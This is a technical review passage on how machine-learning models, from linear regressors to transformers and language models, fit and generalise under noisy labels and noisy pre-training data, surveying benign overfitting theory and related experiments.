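All the labels in this work are clean, and the procedure looks poorly suited to wrong ones. It gives an example that contradicts θ with a margin of −3 about 20 times the weight of one with a margin of zero, whereas the ideal rule when some labels are flipped would reverse a label that clearly contradicts the rest. Separability also has a limit within each prompt. By the formula of Candès and Sur, logistic labels with β = 1 are separable only up to about 2.3d context examples, so a prompt with N = 4d has no max-margin direction for the procedure to approach.

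Pre-training on noisy labels should therefore favour a different weighting of the examples, but Zhang and Cao don't test this. Rysmakhanov and colleagues trained softmax attention on noisy labels, but compared only the distribution of its log-odds with the theory. That comparison doesn't show how the model weights individual examples.

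## Can a model that has memorised wrong labels still generalise?

With fewer than about 2d² pre-training tasks, gradient descent on the one-layer model can fit every query label, including the wrong ones. The earlier rough calculation suggested that the resulting W can still classify new tasks well. This effect is called benign overfitting. Most research on it concerns ordinary training, where each example is a single input rather than a whole task. That research explains what makes benign overfitting possible and how easily it fails.

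### How a wrong label can do no harm

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a linear model can fit n noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. They studied the exact fit with the smallest norm, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

Suppose a linear model is trained on n inputs whose labels depend on k input directions with variance 1. The inputs also vary in J other directions, each with a small variance v, and J is much larger than n. The part of an input that lies in these J directions, its minor part, has an inner product of about Jv with itself but only about √J·v with the minor part of any other input. The model can therefore correct its prediction at one training input by e if it adds e/(Jv) times that input's minor part to its weights, and this hardly affects its other predictions.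 All n corrections together shift the prediction for a new input by about σ√(n/J), where σ² is the noise variance, so memorising the noise adds about σ²n/J to the expected squared error. With n = 100 and J = 10,000, that is 1% of the noise variance.

There are two other costs:

- Estimating the k important weights from noisy labels adds about σ²k/n, as in ordinary regression.
- The minor directions act like a ridge penalty of Jv, which shrinks the important weights by a factor of n/(n + Jv). Their total variance, Jv, therefore has to be small compared with n.

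If k = 5 and v = 0.001 in the same example, estimation adds about 5% of the noise variance, and the important weights come out about 9% too small.

The theorem covers any list of variances. After removing the k largest, Bartlett and colleagues measure how many directions the remaining variances amount to in two ways:

r_k = (sum of the rest) / (largest of the rest)

R_k = (sum of the rest)² / (sum of their squares)

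Both equal J if the remaining variances are J equal values. If k is the smallest value for which r_k exceeds a constant times n, label noise adds σ²(k/n + n/R_k) to the error, up to constants, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. If this k is a sizeable fraction of n, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

The requirements are hard to meet together, because there must be many minor directions but their total variance must be small. Inputs that vary equally in all directions can't meet both. In infinitely many dimensions with fixed variances, only a narrow range of decay rates works. Variances that fall as 1/k² fail, whereas 1/(k log²k) works because it falls just fast enough for the sum to stay finite. Benign overfitting is much easier in a finite dimension that grows faster than n. Adding a small equal variance in every direction is then enough, as long as it is not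 exponentially small.

### When memorising has a fixed cost

Researchers call overfitting tempered when it is between harmless and ruinous, meaning the error settles above the optimum but doesn't keep growing. For example, if J stays at ten times n as the data grow, memorised noise adds about a tenth of the noise variance to the error. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training example behaves similarly. It fits every training label, and if 10% of the labels are wrong, it gets about 10% of clean queries wrong, however much data it has.

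Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, shows that regression usually has a lasting excess error when the true relation isn't linear. In this analysis, each input has a few coordinates with an arbitrary distribution, plus a high-dimensional part that is nearly orthogonal to those of other inputs. If the high-dimensional part of an input has length ℓ, correcting an error e at that input adds e²/ℓ² to the squared norm of the weights. The smallest-norm solution therefore minimises the sum of e²/ℓ², which is least squares with more weight on inputs where ℓ is small.

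When the true relation is linear, this weighting makes no difference in the limit, but otherwise it can. Suppose the only ordinary coordinate is a constant, half the labels are 0 with ℓ² = 1, and the other half are 1 with ℓ² = 4. The best linear rule predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. As the data grows, the smallest-norm solution's prediction converges to 0.2, which has a squared error of 0.34.

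Shamir also argues that benign overfitting on one regression problem can rule it out on another. The best prediction is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. A model that fits every label has zero training loss under either, so training can produce the same model in both cases. If the noise is skewed, the mean and the median differ, and that model can't be optimal for both.

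### Why classification is more forgiving

A classifier only has to get the sign right. Shamir proves that the ordinary coordinates of the max-margin solution converge to the weights that minimise the average squared hinge loss on those coordinates, with each input's loss divided by ℓ². The bound of Zhou and colleagues also uses the squared hinge loss. As in regression, the high-dimensional part has to make up any shortfall in the margin, which adds the square of that shortfall, divided by ℓ², to the squared norm of the weights.

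The minimiser of this loss may not be the best classifier, but its predictions often have the right signs. Shamir shows that if a linear rule separates the true classes, some positive rate of label flipping is harmless for almost any distribution of the ordinary coordinates. With stronger symmetry assumptions, any rate below one half is harmless.

When the only signal coordinate always agrees with the true class and the lengths ℓ are equal, the loss is smallest at the margin given earlier, 1 − 2p toward the true class, which is positive for every p below one half.

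### Attention layers trained on wrong labels

*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to a softmax attention head. Each training example is a sequence of tokens. One token is a class-dependent signal vector of length R, and the others are Gaussian noise of length about √d. The model learns an attention vector, which determines how much weight each token gets, and an output vector, which scores the weighted sum of the tokens. The signal-to-noise ratio is R/√d.

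For n training examples, they find that the ratio has to be at least of order 1/√n. This threshold follows from a rough comparison of norms. An output vector that relies on the two signal vectors needs a squared norm of 2/R², while one that memorises a noise token from every example needs n/d. Relying on the signal therefore takes a smaller norm when R²/d exceeds 2/n. In their experiments with d = 900 and 10% of labels flipped, the boundary between good and poor test accuracy lay close to R²/d = 2.1/n.

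Above the threshold, and with a small enough flip rate, the max-margin solution fits every wrong label and classifies nearly all clean test examples correctly. Gradient descent can get there in two steps if the step size is right:

1. The first step picks up the signal. The model now assigns the mislabelled training examples to their true classes, so they have the highest loss.
2. Those examples dominate the second step, which shifts attention to their noise tokens. On clean and new examples, the signal token still gets enough attention to decide the answer.

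This happened in a run with n = 200, d = 40,000, R = 30 and 5% of labels flipped. With a smaller step size, it took about 150 steps.

Magen and colleagues prove that when the signal is below the threshold, the max-margin solution for two-token sequences still fits all the training labels but misclassifies at least 1/16 of clean test examples. A strong enough signal is therefore necessary and sufficient for the max-margin solution to generalise. For gradient descent, they prove only that it is sufficient.

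In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Sakamoto and Sato (2025) train only the attention weights and keep the output vector fixed. Their sequences also contain faint signal tokens, one of which points to the wrong class, so the model can fit a wrong label by attending to that token. They train on 20 sequences of eight tokens with a label flip rate of 20%.

| d | Signal length R | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Overfitting |
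|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.87 | Harmful |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Benign |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.0 | None |

With the strongest signal, the model does not memorise the wrong labels, so its training accuracy is 0.8. The one-layer transformer went through the same three regimes when its prompts contained wrong labels.

Sakamoto and Sato prove that benign overfitting occurs when R²/d is well below 1/n, which is where Magen and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution fails. The two results are compatible because Sakamoto and Sato's output vector already responds to the signal and can't store noise. The training time their model needs also grows exponentially with d/(nR²), so it fits the training labels long before it generalises, a delay known as grokking. The experiment doesn't locate the boundary, though, because R²/d in the benign run was 0.2, which is four times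 1/n.

They also retrained the last attention layer of pre-trained image and language models with 10% of labels wrong. On news articles, the training loss was zero throughout, and test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 training examples to 77.6% with 1,000. On handwritten digits, the training loss was also close to zero, but test accuracy rose from 88.5% to 91.4%. So on real data, test accuracy can rise or fall as a model memorises more wrong labels. It is hard to predict which will happen, because researchers don't control the signal-to-noise ratio of a real dataset.

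### When does a network learn the wrong labels?

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses the training of a two-layer convolutional network on inputs that each have a signal patch and a noise patch. The paper proves that the network first fits all the correctly labelled examples and assigns the mislabelled ones to their true classes. If training stops there, the test error is exponentially small in d/n. Later the network memorises a fixed share of the wrong labels, and its final test error is at least half the flip rate.

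That lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which every input contains a noise patch from the training data with fresh noise added. As with the finite pool in Bartlett and Long's argument, memorised errors hurt test accuracy because parts of the training data reappear in the test set. The bound doesn't show that the network would fail on entirely new inputs.

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports the opposite order at the very start of training. Its networks, trained on arithmetic with all the data in every step, fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. The paper reports the same pattern on handwritten digits, where 5% of labels were wrong and the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels after one epoch but only 2.86% of the correct ones. The digit result is not evidence of memorising, because a network that is right on 2.86%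 of inputs will match about (100 − 2.86)/9 = 10.8% of wrong labels by chance if those labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. After the second epoch, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones, again close to the 6.0% expected by chance.

Label noise can even help a model generalise if it is redrawn at every training step. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) start with correct labels and flip each one with a small probability at each step. They study a two-layer network trained on data with a signal-to-noise ratio below about 1/√n. Standard gradient descent fits this training data by memorising the noise in the inputs, and its test error is at least 0.24. With random flips, the training loss stays high, but the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C.

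Randomly flipping labels during training discourages memorising because it penalises confident predictions. With flip probability p, the average gradient from an example falls to zero when its margin reaches log((1 − p)/p), which is 2.2 at p = 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that this keeps the memorised noise at a constant level while the signal shared by all examples continues to grow. In their tests on photographs with added noise, random flips improved accuracy more as the noise got stronger.

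### Rules hidden inside networks that fit noise

A network can learn the right rule and still give wrong answers because the memorised labels outweigh the rule in its output. Liu and Lu's main experiment shows this for addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They replaced a share of the labels with random wrong answers, then trained two-layer networks with up to 4,097 hidden units on half of the 12,769 possible pairs for 200,000 epochs. Once a network was large enough to fit all the labels, making it larger improved its test accuracy or left it unchanged.

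When trained on correct labels, such networks represent numbers as waves. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the answer. Each set follows a cosine, and all three cosines have the same frequency. The phases for a and b add up to the phase for the answer. The outputs of many such units reinforce each other at the right answer.

Liu and Lu looked for this rule in networks trained on wrong labels. For each unit, they found the strongest frequency in its answer weights, kept that frequency in all three sets of its weights and deleted the rest. Even with 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy. The deleted part mostly reproduced the wrong labels. The filter doesn't create the relation between the phases, so the network must have learned it.

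The problem is easier than 80% noise suggests, because the correct answer still appears 20% of the time, while any particular wrong answer appears about 0.7% of the time. In binary classification, 40% noise leaves only three correct labels for every two wrong ones.

To extract the rule, Liu and Lu also had to know that it consists of waves. When they kept only the most important units and ignored their wave structure, test accuracy improved much less. The rule is therefore spread over many units that also store wrong labels. In a transformer trained on noisy modular addition, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

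For images, no such formula is available. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) introduced a more general test, which builds a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations of one layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, applied this method and a simpler linear version to seven combinations of network and image dataset. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random classes. (With ten classes, replacing 80% leaves 28% of labels correct, because some random draws hit the right class.)

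The linear probe works as follows:

1. Group the training examples by their given labels, wrong ones included.
2. Find the main direction of the layer's activations in each group.
3. Assign a new input to the class whose direction matches its activations best.

Early in training, the probes and the network generally improved together in test accuracy. The network's accuracy then dropped as it memorised wrong labels, while the accuracy of the best probes usually dropped less. Ketha and Ramaswamy also replaced the network's output weights with the probe's class directions. In most cases this raised the network's test accuracy without further training. The share of training labels that the edited networks matched was usually only about as large as the share that were correct, so the edit had removed most of the memorisation. ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, was the main exception.

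Averaging probably explains much of this. The main direction of a group reflects what most of its members have in common, so scattered wrong labels have little influence on it. A standard logistic-regression probe, which is trained to fit the wrong labels, did worse than the linear probe at high noise. The one-layer transformer showed a similar contrast between a single gradient step and the max-margin solution.

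Not all of the hidden accuracy comes from training, though. The original probe, which uses several directions per class, was well above chance even on untrained networks. At 80% noise, it did better on the untrained network than on the trained one in three of the seven combinations, while the linear probe did so in only one.

### What carries over to pre-training on tasks

In pre-training, each "example" is a task matrix A_τ. The tasks share a signal, which is the part of A_τ along the identity matrix. Each task has its own centre, so the tasks don't share a signal vector as Magen and colleagues' sequences do.

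The condition of Bartlett and colleagues can be roughly worked out for this case, though none of these papers does the calculation. If the signal is strong enough to neglect the spread, a share 1/d of the squared length of A_τ lies along the identity. The rest is divided evenly among about d²/2 other directions, which can absorb the wrong labels. The condition would then require many more than d tasks, so that the model learns the identity part, but many fewer than d²/2, so that the memorised wrong labels do little harm to predictions.

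At d = 1,000, this means a number of tasks well above 1,000 and well below 500,000. With 10,000 tasks, memorising adds about 10,000/500,000, or 2%, to the unavoidable squared error. A result about regression is relevant here because, in this range, the max-margin W has a margin of exactly 1 on every task, so it is also the smallest-norm exact fit. The norm comparison used above for attention gives the same lower limit. Fitting the correct labels with a multiple of the identity requires a squared norm of d/R⁴, and memorising B tasks separately requires about B/R⁴, so the identity solution has the smaller norm once B exceeds d.

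This kind of overfitting is benign only when new tasks resemble the training tasks, as the theorems for ordinary training assume. A transformer may also get prompts with a much weaker signal. If new tasks have R̃ = 5 and 200 context examples, each direction other than the identity has about 25 times as much variance relative to the signal as it had in pre-training, and the memorised noise starts to matter. In the earlier example with 10,000 tasks and 10% wrong query labels, the error on such tasks was 6%. Because the noise is in W, it affects every future prompt, and the error would be about 4% even with unlimited context examples.

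The one-layer model also has a counterpart to Liu and Lu's filter. Replacing W with the nearest multiple of the identity, (tr(W)/d)·I, removes everything the model has memorised about particular tasks. If the trace is positive, the model then does plain averaging. As with the waves, this works only because we know what form the rule should take.

Randomly flipping correct query labels during training, as Huang and colleagues do, would probably help the one-layer model less than it helps their network. If B is below d², the one-layer model can give every task a margin of exactly log((1 − p)/p), which minimises the average loss under random flips. The flips would keep W finite, but the model would still fit each training task individually. Their network benefits because it has a nonlinear layer in which signal and noise compete to grow.

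None of the theorems above covers the max-margin W when query labels are wrong. Bartlett and colleagues assume that an input has independent coordinates after a suitable rotation, but the entries of A_τ are products of the same few numbers. Shamir cites an exact error formula by Montanari and co-workers for max-margin classifiers with noisy labels, but it requires Gaussian inputs. Shamir's own theorem comes closest, since it allows wrong labels and almost any distribution for the signal coordinates. But it assumes that this distribution stays fixed as the dimension grows, while the identity's share of A_τ shrinks as 1/d.

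The networks studied by Liu and Lu and by Ketha and Ramaswamy store one fixed rule in their weights, such as how to add or how to recognise a digit. These experiments therefore also leave open whether a deep transformer that has memorised wrong query labels still contains a sound procedure for learning from a prompt.

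## Does noise in the training text change how language models learn in context?

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. A corrupted token is therefore first a wrong training target and then part of the context for everything that follows. Noise in the context and noise in the query had separate effects in the one-layer model, but the two usually occur together in ordinary text, which is not divided into tasks with context labels and query labels.

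Researchers who add noise to pre-training text also use a different kind of noise, mostly random or scrambled tokens rather than plausible wrong answers. The predictions of GPT-2 models trained on noisy regression can be checked against ridge regression, and the experiment with 30% corrupted labels used a rule extracted from clean training as its reference. Nobody knows the best rule for predicting web text, so researchers have no known algorithm to compare a language model with, and most studies report loss or accuracy instead.

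Only three of the results below concern the procedure that a model learns, and the rest concern how well it performs. The three are a theory about which features large models use, a measurement of attention between corrupted tokens, and a set of experiments on step-by-step calculation.

### Why larger models might be less robust

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) try to explain why flipped labels in a prompt seem to hurt large language models more than small ones in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* They use the one-layer formula for regression, with inputs that vary more in some directions than others. They define the model's size as the rank of W, the number of independent directions the model can use.

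The pre-training labels are clean. For the r directions with the largest variance, the best W of rank r therefore has the entries derived earlier for regression, with σ² = 0:

N/((N + 1)vᵢ + V),

where vᵢ is the variance of direction i and V is the sum of the variances. All other entries are zero, so a small model is a truncated copy of a large one.

Suppose a test prompt has M examples with label noise of variance σ², and the task depends only on directions that the small model already uses. The large model still estimates a weight for each extra direction, although the correct weight is zero. If the pre-training prompts were long, each extra direction adds about

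(signal variance + σ²)/M

to the expected squared error. With a signal variance of 1, 16 examples and ten extra directions, the large model's error is higher by 0.63 on clean prompts and by 1.25 at σ² = 1. Clean prompts have a cost too because their inputs are random.

By the same formulas, adding a direction helps when it carries more than (signal variance + σ²)/(M − 1) of the task's signal variance. In the example, this threshold is 6.7% of the signal on clean prompts and 13% at σ² = 1. Noise raises the threshold, which favours small models, while longer prompts lower it, which favours large ones.

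Shi and colleagues conclude that large models lose robustness relative to small ones only when pre-training and the prompt are both noisy. Both conditions follow from the formulas. With unlimited clean examples, the extra error disappears. If no pre-training task had depended on the extra directions, even a full-rank W would have zeros in those directions.

But "pre-training noise" here means unimportant or harmful features that the model learned to use from the pre-training tasks, not wrong labels. Noisy labels would have the opposite effect in this model, making a large model less sensitive to noisy prompts. As shown earlier, they shrink the entries of W, especially those for low-variance directions. With N = 20 and V = 10, label noise of variance 10 during pre-training would cut the penalty for an extra direction by almost two-thirds if that direction has variance 0.25, and by 18% if it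 has variance 4.

Shi and colleagues also analyse a nonlinear case, in which the label is the product of two hidden features, each +1 or −1. Pre-training tasks mostly use a few important features. In their example with eight features, the best model with four attention heads handles only tasks on the two important ones. The best model with eight heads handles tasks on every pair, but lets through twice as much noise (measured by its squared size) from features irrelevant to the task.

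### What happens when labels in the prompt are wrong?

To test the theory, Shi and colleagues prompted Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with 16 labelled examples from each of five text-classification datasets and flipped a growing share of the labels. Large models were more accurate than small ones when no labels were flipped, but they lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while the small models' accuracy changed little.

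This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that large models learn more from the prompt. When every label is flipped, the prompt is a consistent, noise-free set of examples of the reversed rule, and a good in-context learner should follow that rule. The regression theory doesn't cover this case, because its noise averages to zero and never reverses the signal.

Whether following flipped labels counts as a failure depends on how researchers score the answers. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) flipped the labels in both the examples and the test set, so the reversed answer was correct. Models with only 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters learned the reversed tasks. Two of them, Mamba2 and Zamba2, replace some or all of the attention layers with a different mechanism. So small models don't always ignore flipped labels, although this result may not carry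 over to small transformers.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *Bigger Is Safer* that larger models are more robust to flipped labels. They tested 21 models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stays above 70%. In the Qwen2.5 family, with eight examples in the prompt, that share rose from 0.44 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.59 for the 3-billion-parameter model. With four examples, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 3-billion-parameter one.

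This doesn't necessarily contradict the Llama results, since a model that starts at 95% can lose more accuracy than one that starts at 72% and still stay above 70% for longer. The measure itself has problems, though:

- When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about the rule. A model that still scores above 70% must be using what it already knew about, say, safe and unsafe text.
- The flipped share in the experiment went up to 0.5, so the values above that can't be direct measurements.
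- A model below 70% on clean prompts has no tolerance by definition. This accounts for at least some of the strong correlation (0.90) between clean accuracy and tolerance.

The accompanying theory is no more convincing, because it assumes that one layer of linear attention performs exact ridge regression, when such a layer can only take a single gradient step.

According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), adding irrelevant context changed the benchmark accuracy of GPT-5.5 by at most 0.9% and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1%. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, but the gains and losses partly offset each other. This instability tended to grow with the length of the added text.

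Wrong labels have a much larger effect. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) tested five current models on five tasks, such as predicting whether a short protein fragment assembles into larger structures. Three were language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and Gemma-4 31B). The other two return probabilities for a fixed set of labels instead of text. Each prompt contained 120 to 328 labelled examples, and in one condition every label was wrong. The models were scored by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results across classes. A perfect score is 1.

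Changing the labels lowered macro-F1 by between 0.17 and 0.69, with a mean of 0.43. Removing the examples lowered it by 0.22 on average. Wrong labels were worse than no examples in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and task, and all three exceptions involved the models that don't generate text. If these models had relied only on prior knowledge or on the inputs in the prompt, wrong labels should not have been worse than no labels. With every label changed, the scores were between 0.13 and 0.28, which suggests that the models mostly followed the labels they saw.

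Zhao and colleagues also suggest that pre-training knowledge partly protects a model from wrong labels, because these labels did comparatively more damage on a dataset published after the models' training cutoffs. This evidence is weak, since the largest single drop came on the self-assembly task, whose data appeared in 2024.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of noise in pre-training, because they compare finished models that differ in size, data and training method instead of varying only the noise in the training text. The peptide experiment can't identify the in-context algorithm either. In the binary classification tasks analysed earlier, plain averaging and the reweighting rule both reverse their answers when every label in the prompt is reversed. Telling them apart would require flipping a minority of the labels and measuring how much influence each example keeps.

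### Random tokens in the pre-training text

A few studies control the noise in pre-training data. Ru, Xie and colleagues measured how much noise raises the loss of a small GPT-2 model (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, 2025). Zhang, Garg and colleagues asked whether noise can make training fail outright (*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, 2026). Guo, Peng and colleagues tried to make models more tolerant of noise (*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, 2026).

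| Study | Type of noise | Share of noise | Parameters | Main outcome | Evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Random tokens added to the corpus | 1%, 5%, 20% | 124 million | Loss on clean text rises by about 0.2% at 5% noise and 1% at 20% | Performance |
| Zhang, Garg and colleagues | Random tokens inserted into documents or written over them | 5% to 70% | 480 million to 5.2 billion | Some runs diverge, more often in deeper models | Training stability |
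| Guo and colleagues | Whole sequences replaced, spans replaced, or tokens shuffled | Up to 50% | 160 million and 1 billion | A short synthetic stage lowers the loss at every noise level | Performance, and attention between corrupted tokens |

Ru and colleagues found that random tokens in the training data increased loss surprisingly little. Their explanation assumes that gibberish and real text never begin in the same way, so learning to predict gibberish need not, in principle, make a model worse at predicting English. But when labels are noisy, the same input can come with a right or a wrong label, and nothing marks which is which, so the noise changes the best prediction. A model's tolerance of random tokens is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of wrong answers in otherwise normal text.

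Loss on clean text may not reflect a model's other abilities, either. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal features and tested them on four datasets. The average accuracy of a linear classifier was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% with 5% noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, even though that model had a lower loss on clean text than the one trained on 5% ordinary random noise. But the drop disappeared with a slightly more flexible classifier, so the features probably hadn't lost much information. The test doesn't measure in-context learning, because these classifiers learn by changing their own weights.

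*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) likewise found that models trained to predict the next token were robust. It also tested image classifiers trained from scratch on data with some wrong labels, which is closer to the label noise in the earlier sections. Noise reduced accuracy on small datasets but hardly at all on the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million images. The paper attributes the difference to ImageNet's larger amount of correct data, which provides enough signal to outweigh the errors.

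### When noise makes training fail

Zhang, Garg and colleagues ran each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss rose well above its previous minimum and stayed there for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data diverged. For a model with 540 million parameters, no runs diverged at 30% noise and all of them did at 70%.

Noise did the most damage when it used only a few distinct tokens, such as digits. It hardly mattered whether those tokens were common or rare in ordinary text. Inserting noise between real tokens was worse than overwriting them. Depth mattered much more than width. With only 5% noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs.

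They attribute the difference from the earlier study to the type of noise, because Ru and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary. But the amount of noise and the model size may be enough to explain it. Ru and colleagues tested only up to 20% noise, on a model with 124 million parameters, and the larger model above was still stable at 30%.

Training failures caused by noise can be recognised by attention scores that grow so large that the softmax puts almost all its weight on one position. In settings where noise caused divergence, the largest score exceeded about 1,800 early in training. The corresponding threshold for divergence caused by too high a learning rate was about 4,000. Normalising the vectors that produce the scores prevented every noise-induced failure, even at 70% noise. Removing the noise was still better, because the loss on clean tokens rose with noise even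 in stable runs.

This is evidence about how training fails, but it doesn't show whether a model that trains successfully on noisy text uses its prompt differently.

### A synthetic stage before pre-training

Guo and colleagues first trained their models briefly on artificial sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. These sequences look like noise but contain patterns that span many tokens. This stage used 65 million tokens for the model with 1 billion parameters. At 15% noise, that model then needed 49% less natural text to reach the same loss as one that skipped this stage.

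The stage also helps when the text is clean. In one set of runs with the smaller model, it lowered the final loss by 0.026 without noise and by 0.052 at 50% noise, so about half the gain at the highest noise level may come from better training in general. Starting with purely random tokens had almost no effect, and the same was true of artificial sequences that matched only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples, so the benefit seems to come from long-range patterns.

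To see what had changed inside the models, Guo and colleagues measured the share of corrupted tokens' attention that went to earlier corrupted tokens. This share grew during noisy training in models that skipped the synthetic stage. It started higher in models that had gone through that stage, but fell below the other models' share within 2,000 steps and stayed there. The difference was largest in layers 8 to 11 and grew with the noise level.

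So how a model processes noisy text depends partly on what it learned beforehand. But the lower attention may not cause the lower loss, since both could result from some other effect of the synthetic stage. The measurement is also of attention to random tokens, and a model could stop attending to those without changing how it learns from labelled examples.

### Errors in step-by-step calculations

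In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences that contain wrong answers. Each sequence starts with a list of bits, written as +1 or −1, and ends with their product, called the parity. Some sequences go straight from the bits to the parity, while others first list the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, which makes each step easy to learn.

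Suppose a quarter of the training sequences include the steps. After training on clean data, the model writes out the steps correctly about a quarter of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so its accuracy is 62.5%. If it always picks the most likely next token, it skips the steps and does no better than chance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then makes the model write out the steps more often, and accuracy quickly rises to 100%.

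Tsilivis and colleagues added two kinds of noise to the pre-training sequences:

- **A wrong final answer.** Flipping 20% of the final answers lowers the accuracy after pre-training from 62.5% to 57.5%. Reinforcement learning needed about as many samples as before.
- **Errors at every step.** Each running product is wrong with a fixed probability, and later steps continue from the wrong value. For 50 bits, their formula gives an accuracy of 54.6% after pre-training if 1% of steps are wrong. At 10% it gives 50%, the same as guessing.

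Even at 10%, reinforcement learning could produce accurate models, although it needed moderately more samples and failed more easily when the model chose its tokens more randomly. The model must have learned something useful about the steps during pre-training, even though its accuracy afterward did not reflect it.

This is better evidence about the model's procedure than a loss curve, because the model writes out its intermediate results. But it doesn't test in-context learning in the sense used so far, which requires working out a new rule from labelled examples. Here the rule is the same in every sequence, and the model stores it in its weights.

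Tsilivis and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation open, but a plausible one is that even if 10% of steps are wrong, the correct value is still the most likely one at every step. A model that has learned these probabilities and always picks the most likely value will get the whole calculation right, whereas one that samples in proportion to them will almost certainly make several mistakes in 50 steps. The same reasoning applied earlier to wrong query labels, and it would also explain why more random sampling made reinforcement learning less reliable.
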